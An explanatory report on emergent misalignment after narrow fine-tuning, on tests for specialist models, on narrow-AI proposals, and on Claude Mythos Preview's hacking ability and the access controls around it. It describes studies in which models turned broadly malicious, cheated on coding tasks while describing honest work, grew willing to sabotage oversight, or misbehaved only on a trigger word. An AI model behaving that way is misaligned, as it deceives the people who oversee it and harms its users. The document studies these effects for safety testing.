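A model trained only on bad medical advice can become malicious on unrelated topics, even though "give bad advice about medicine" would fit the training data just as well. One explanation is that the model already has a general malicious character to draw on from pretraining, but not one limited to medicine.

A simplified calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose the model weighs three kinds of adviser:

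| Adviser | Starting weight | Chance of a wrong medical answer | Chance of a wrong answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | almost 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Malicious about everything | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Malicious only about medicine | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% |

After three wrong medical answers, the generally malicious adviser is about 730 times as likely as the careful one. It is still 100 times as likely as the adviser who is malicious only about medicine. More medical examples would not change that ratio, because both advisers are equally likely to give those answers. But three correct answers in other fields would make the narrow adviser about ten times as likely as the general one. Training adjusts parameters and doesn't weigh hypotheses like this, so the calculation shows only why narrow data might have a broad effect.

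Soligo, Turner and their colleagues have tested this idea in several papers. Soligo and colleagues tested it most directly in 2026, when they compared broad with narrow misalignment and argued that the broad kind is easier to induce, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). Earlier, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues had built new sets of narrowly harmful examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. After training on these, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, according to Wang and colleagues. The effect appeared even with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, attached to a single matrix in the model. An adapter that small can't hold much detail, which fits the idea that training strengthens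 a tendency the model already has.

### Looking for a persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for that tendency with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after harmful training, took the 1,000 that had become most active, and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest effect came from a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

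OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature that had weakened most in misaligned models corresponded to the ordinary helpful assistant. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests where the persona comes from, but it doesn't show that removing those stories would prevent the effect.

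Li and colleagues dispute that harmful training replaces one character with another. Before training a model on harmful data, they used its internal activity to measure how similar 822 user requests were to that data. After training, the model gave less malicious answers to less similar requests. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. When they instead told a model to be evil, similarity to the training data made no difference.

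Li and colleagues also converted medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Earlier work by Soligo's group had found that training on different kinds of harmful data shifts models internally in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this in one model for medical and financial advice, where the shifts had a similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction). The similarity between the shifts for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, or practically none.

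Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers averaged requests in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model, and both choices tend to raise a correlation. Their judge model's scores also matched human ratings only moderately, with a correlation of 0.60. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment varied between questions and that the original model's internal activity helped to predict where it would appear, so a complete change of character looks unlikely. The two accounts are partly compatible, since persona features may drive the bad behaviour while similarity to the training data affects where it appears.

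### Artificial data and small effects

The most serious objection is that almost all these experiments use data that one model wrote to mislead another, and such data differs from human mistakes. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Betley and colleagues leave data not written by models for future work.

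The share of bad data also matters. In mixed sets of 6,000 examples, subtly wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment when they made up 25% of the health data, but in code they had to make up 75%. A company that checks its training data should be able to stay below those levels, although each was measured in a single field and both come from one family of models.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeats the experiments with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B and describes the misalignment as low in rate but broad in content. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 misaligned answers a month for a company that answers a million questions in that time.

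Studies also disagree about how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also produced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. They found that the misalignment itself was highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. A company that finds the problem may therefore not be able to fix it with a few hundred good examples.

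### Losing refusals after ordinary training

A model can become less safe without becoming malicious. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The compliant models helped with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment, so a test for one problem can miss the other.

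Fine-tuning on harmless data can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) first used RL to train models to refuse 1,000 harmful prompts and answer 1,000 harmless ones. The models refused fewer harmful requests after they were fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Later RL for helpfulness also weakened safety. In these tests, safety scores fell as the models moved further from their starting point, which is the kind of forgetting that KL divergence helps to track. Larger models lost less of their safety training.

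Their remedy, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), changes the earlier safety training. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward of the current model. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all the models that later training could reach within a set KL distance. This sounds impossible to calculate, but for each prompt it reduces to raising

$$-\lambda\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

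where *r* is the reward for a sampled answer and a smaller λ gives bad answers more weight. Suppose one model earns 0.8 for every answer, while another earns 1 for four answers in five and 0 for the fifth. Both average 0.8, so ordinary RL rates them equally. With λ at 0.2, FRPO rates the first at 0.80 and the second at only 0.32, because later training could easily make that fifth answer more common. When λ is very large, FRPO becomes ordinary RL again.

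Models trained with FRPO kept more of their refusals and learned the new mathematics task about as well. To see whether the method protects other skills, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ (programming) before code | MBPP+ after code |
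|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-average RL | 73.0 | 42.3 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 61.8 |

At the best setting, FRPO prevented about 70% of the loss in mathematics, and the model's final programming score was almost the same as after group-average RL. Some of the loss may again be due to answer format. FRPO seems to protect only what its reward covers. When Mistral models with FRPO safety training were then trained on school mathematics, their score on HumanEval, the basic programming test, fell from 31.1% to 24.4%. The drop was similar for models with ordinary safety training.

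A company that starts from an open-weight model could run a safety stage like this before training on its own field. But the method assumes that later training keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, and months of specialist RL might move it further away.

### What to test in a legal or medical specialist

The experiments give little reason to expect emergent misalignment when a company trains on correct, well-checked work. Correct legal and medical advice didn't cause it in OpenAI's tests. The more likely problem is that the model stops refusing harmful requests, and this is fairly easy to check. The company can give the specialist and its base model the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. A medical specialist should still answer a nurse's question about a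 fatal dose while refusing someone who wants to poison a relative.

Faulty rewards are a more serious concern than occasional errors in the data. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training made medical answers less accurate while their rubric scores rose, so a developer can accidentally reward wrong advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether this leads to misalignment in other fields. It would be worth having experts judge the accuracy of a sample of high-scoring answers throughout training, without using the rubric.

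The company should also ask the model open-ended questions outside its field, within the real product and with its usual instructions and document templates. Misalignment was often stronger when a question resembled the training data, and Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request. A legal model that seems harmless in an ordinary chat window might behave differently when it answers as a memo.

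Detecting rare behaviour takes many samples. If a model gives a malicious answer once in 500 attempts, asking each of the 44 questions in OpenAI's test set once would miss the behaviour 92% of the time. It takes about 1,500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one malicious answer.

Asking questions isn't enough to test a specialist model that uses tools for misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had failed to warn of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests such as a security exercise with no permitted solution, where the right response is to stop. Testers could similarly ask a legal model for a precedent that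 doesn't exist and check whether it admits that it found none.

The written reasoning is an unreliable guide in such tests, because some models cheated while describing honest work. Internal features may give earlier warning. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A company that trains an open-weight model has the access to look for such features, but one that rents a tuned model usually has to rely on the supplier to do it.

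## Proposals to build only narrow AI, tested against cybersecurity models

Some safety researchers see a specialist model's limits as the main reason to build one. Eric Drexler and Anthony Aguirre have each argued that people could get most of what they want from advanced AI without a general agent that acts on its own. Cybersecurity in 2026 is a hard test of this idea. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, became very good at breaking into computers, though Anthropic says it never explicitly trained it to do this. Developers have mostly responded by restricting who can use this skill rather than building models without it.

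### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals in the world. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. These would be a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or checking another system's design. He expected the collection to become as capable as any general agent in four steps:

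1. Developers automate parts of AI research, such as the search for better network designs.
2. The resulting systems speed up further research, so progress builds on itself without any one system rewriting itself.
3. Developing a new service on request becomes a service too.
4. A collection that can keep adding services can eventually cover any task.

In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought that AI development already largely followed it and that developers would be safer if they kept to it.

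A service in this sense performs a narrow task but may have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is a translation system, which benefits from knowing psychology, history and chemistry but only has to turn one text into another. He argues that such a system needn't behave strategically, even if its knowledge is superhuman. A general model that a company uses only for translation almost fits this description, except that it could do many other jobs if someone asked.

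Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. A developer can test a finished translator at length, and it stays the same after release. An agent that keeps rewriting itself may no longer be the system the developer tested. Developers can also limit a service's size, the information it receives and what it remembers between jobs, and have independent systems check each other's work.

Experiments on specialist models fit poorly with Drexler's expectation that strong optimisation for a bounded task will discourage everything else, so that a component will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". RL on mathematics often improved models' scores in other fields, and it was hard to predict what models would forget. Pressure to work efficiently may stop a model from using an unneeded skill during its task, but the model can still have that skill and use it when asked.

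### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Drexler mostly made a forecast, whereas Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes laws. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy means acting independently, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at mental tasks. Aguirre calls controllable systems outside this overlap "Tool AI". He would treat different systems roughly like this:

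| System | What it lacks | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | generality | existing regulation, with no extra liability |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | high intelligence | lower liability |
| Capable general system that can hardly act on its own | autonomy | lower liability |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | autonomy and generality | an exemption that is easier still to claim |
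| Full AGI | nothing | strict liability, in some cases criminal liability for individuals |

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. Aguirre would also make the liability shared, so that every company involved is responsible and they settle who pays among themselves. A developer could avoid strict and shared liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Narrowness is just one way to qualify, so a general model that only answers questions might qualify too.

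Aguirre also wants hard caps on computing as a backstop to the liability rules. They would start at $10^{27}$ total operations for a model and its output, and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running it. When he wrote, no system had used as many as $10^{27}$ operations in training. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the cap on total operations in about 116 days. Aguirre thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

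He acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken the caps. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading models improved at the same rate, after three years a model within a fixed cap could match one that would originally have needed about 16 times as much computing. The caps also don't depend on a model's breadth, so a cyberattack specialist and a general assistant that used the same amount of computing would be equally legal.

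### The argument for narrow systems

The two proposals support an argument with four premises:

1. A narrow system has fewer ways to cause harm, because it lacks most of the skills it would need.
2. Developers can test it more thoroughly, because they know its task in advance.
3. They can restrict a dangerous system to qualified users without taking other tools away from everyone else.
4. Narrow systems can together supply nearly everything that people want from a general one.

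The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Without it, the argument shows only that narrow systems are safer, and people might reasonably accept some added risk for a much more useful system.

The first premise is about how many skills a system has, but a single skill can be enough to cause enormous damage. Aguirre accepts this in a footnote, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Regulators would then have to judge each skill by what people could do with it, whether or not there is also a rule about generality.

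Narrow services can also become parts of an agent. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services could make dangerous agents easier to build. He expects someone to build AGI unless others actively prevent it. Aguirre wants developers to combine limited components into systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, with people in control. The safety of such a system depends much more on that control than on how narrow its parts are. A user who replaces the human approvals with an automatic loop has built something very close to what Aguirre wants to restrict.

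The last reply is that general models may be cheaper, because many customers share the cost of pretraining. Drexler answers that companies can reuse well-tested components, and that a general agent adds little that a collection of services can't provide. His answer seems right for a company that wants translations or aircraft designs, but less convincing for an investor who wants a system to make money unsupervised by any legal means. Drexler himself lists money-maximisers among the hardest problems for his model.

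Most of the commercial specialists in earlier sections don't satisfy the first premise. Composer and Tenet started from large general models, so their specialised training added to broad knowledge and skill they already had. A model with the kind of narrowness the safety argument depends on would probably require restricted pretraining or a reliable way to remove skills afterwards. Developers would then lose much of the cost advantage of starting from a good open-weight model. Aguirre's liability rules would partly offset this by making autonomous general systems more expensive to sell, but only in countries that adopted them.

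### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of how well the model finds software flaws and writes exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, covering about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. The most severe result from Opus 4.6 was a single crash of moderate severity.

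The model also reduced the skill its users needed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Outsiders can't yet check most of the findings, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published its account. Anthropic released cryptographic fingerprints of some of the details so others can later confirm that it had them at the time.

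Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model for this skill, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws. The explanation is plausible, since a programmer who can work out why a program crashes has much of the knowledge needed to make it crash deliberately. Composer 2.5 did something similar on a smaller scale when, during its coding tasks, it decompiled Java code, a standard technique for finding security flaws.

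Other evidence points to a general cause. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, its main safety document, that scores rose strikingly on many kinds of test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that leading models could complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from measurements of general software work by METR, a research non-profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rose well above the earlier cyber trend at about the same time as Mythos Preview, which would be an odd coincidence if the jump came from something specific to Anthropic's training.

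A footnote in the same AISI post gives some evidence that hacking skill doesn't simply follow coding skill. Mythos Preview was far above AISI's cyber trend, but adding it to the software trend shortens that trend's doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0. However, Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, so AISI can't accurately measure the size of the cyber jump.

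A model "not explicitly trained" for a skill could still have trained on many related tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its coding tasks involved memory errors, crashes or security repairs. Such tasks suit RL very well, because automatic tools detect memory errors almost perfectly. A developer could add thousands of them to make a model better at fixing code and unintentionally make it better at attacking software. To test properly whether the skill came from general improvement, Anthropic would have to train a second version without any security-related tasks and give it the same Firefox flaws. It has published no such comparison, so its explanation remains likely but unproven.

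### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5:

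| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |

With only ten attempts each, chance could account for the difference between three and six. But the newer version also completed a second network, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before.

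Small gains in reliability can greatly increase a model's success at long attacks. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. General training that makes a model slightly more reliable at each step could therefore double its success at a long attack without teaching it anything new about hacking.

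AISI's first comparison included two of OpenAI's specialised coding models, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6, a general model. This is some evidence against the idea that dangerous skills are found mainly in specialised models, although each Codex model had only five attempts with the full computing budget, and GPT-5.3-Codex was also good at a lot of work outside coding.

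The simulation is easier than a real attack. AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalise them for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but on a guarded network the first failure might alert someone.

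Anthropic's method for finding software flaws shows how limited tasks can combine into a dangerous capability. One run of the model rates each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. Separate runs then examine one file each, and a final run checks whether a reported flaw is real and important. Any of these tasks could be a modest service in Drexler's sense, and the last is the kind of independent check he recommends. Together, they found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000. Anthropic used one general model throughout, but an attacker could assign the same tasks to separate specialised models.

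Aguirre's categories don't fit hacking well. Mythos Preview is general, highly capable and able to work for hours on its own, so Anthropic would probably face strict liability for it unless the company could show that it was safe. A model trained only for cyberattacks might be just as dangerous to a hospital's network, but its developer could claim lower liability because the model lacks generality. The exception Aguirre suggests for virology would have to cover hacking as well.

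### Separate models or separate permissions

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. The project restricts only who can use the model, which Anthropic describes as general-purpose.

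Anthropic followed with Claude Mythos 5, which is restricted, and Claude Fable 5, which is public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as a version for general use that limits what users can do. Anthropic covers both in a single system card and often refers to them as one model, so they appear to differ mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presumably keep this arrangement. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, a single model whose safeguards vary by user.

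On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access for security professionals. All three include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Qualifying users get advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocks from classifiers, programs that detect and stop dangerous requests or answers. These users work with the same models that others use for ordinary work, so the specialisation is in what Anthropic allows them to do.

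Other products have separate cyber names, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The names don't show whether the developer trained the model further on security work, trained it to refuse less often, or removed a filter without changing the parameters. Only further security training would make the model a specialist in the sense that Composer and Tenet are.

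Test scores also don't easily show whether a cybersecurity model is more capable than the ordinary version or just refuses less. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows AISI's results for GPT-5.5-Cyber on the 32-step network, where it got further than older models with the same amount of computing. But an ordinary model that refuses to attack will score badly even if it is capable of the attack. A fair comparison would test the cyber version against the ordinary version with its refusals and filters switched off. Similar scores would suggest that the two differ mainly in what they refuse and what their filters block.

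Checking users makes sense in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often make the same request. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to find a flaw in a popular program, and ten of them plan to exploit it. A filter based only on the request has to allow all 1,000 or none. Checking each person's identity and employer might let through 900 of the 990 defenders and stop nine of the ten attackers. It would also turn away the other 90 defenders, perhaps students or volunteers who can't prove what they do.

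### Models that design proteins and DNA

Biological design models are an even clearer argument against counting skills. Developers train them on protein or DNA sequences, and the models propose new ones, such as a protein that binds to a chosen target. The task is bounded, much like translation, because the model takes in one sequence or description and produces another. The model needs no autonomy and may be useless for anything else. Yet a model that predicted how a mutation changes a virus could help one laboratory design a vaccine and another make the virus harder to stop.

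A design model isn't a weapon by itself, because the user would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But a general model could supply some of the missing know-how. It could plan the work and interpret the results while the design model proposed the sequences, and testing either model alone might miss what they could do together. Aguirre notes that the former US executive order on AI already treated biological capabilities differently in some ways. Rules of that kind depend on how dangerous the subject is, so they apply however narrow the model is.

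### Can restricted access replace narrow training?

Restricted access can achieve the third premise, that only qualified people use a dangerous skill, without relying on the other three. It also lets defenders use the most capable model available, and a developer can tighten or loosen the rules in a day without retraining the model. If Anthropic is right about where the skill came from, restricted access may be the only practical option in cybersecurity, because a developer can hardly remove the ability to find flaws from a model that customers pay to use for repairing them.

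Biology may be different, because few people who use a general model to write code or review contracts need expert virology. A developer could leave much of that material out of training without making the model much less useful to them. Narrow training therefore looks most practical where the dangerous skill overlaps little with what ordinary customers buy. The design models are the exception because the dangerous skill is the product, so access controls are again the obvious safeguard.

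Those controls offer less protection than training a model that lacks the skill. Anthropic describes breaking its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible, whereas no prompt can extract an ability that a model doesn't have. Someone who stole the model's parameters would get the full skill without the external filters. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that even closed models will spread unless their developers can give very strong assurance of security. A qualified user could also misuse the model, or have their account stolen by someone who would.

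Controls on users also don't restrict what a model does on its own. Anthropic has had cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, and the controls a company places on customers don't cover its own test systems. The original argument for narrow AI is strongest here, because a translation system that had never learned to attack a network couldn't do so by accident or because a faulty reward had changed its behaviour.

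Defenders also have limited time. Anthropic says it aims to let them repair important software before similar models become widely available, but by May GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on the 32-step network. OpenAI can restrict its model too, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not, because users could run it without a filter and train it not to refuse.
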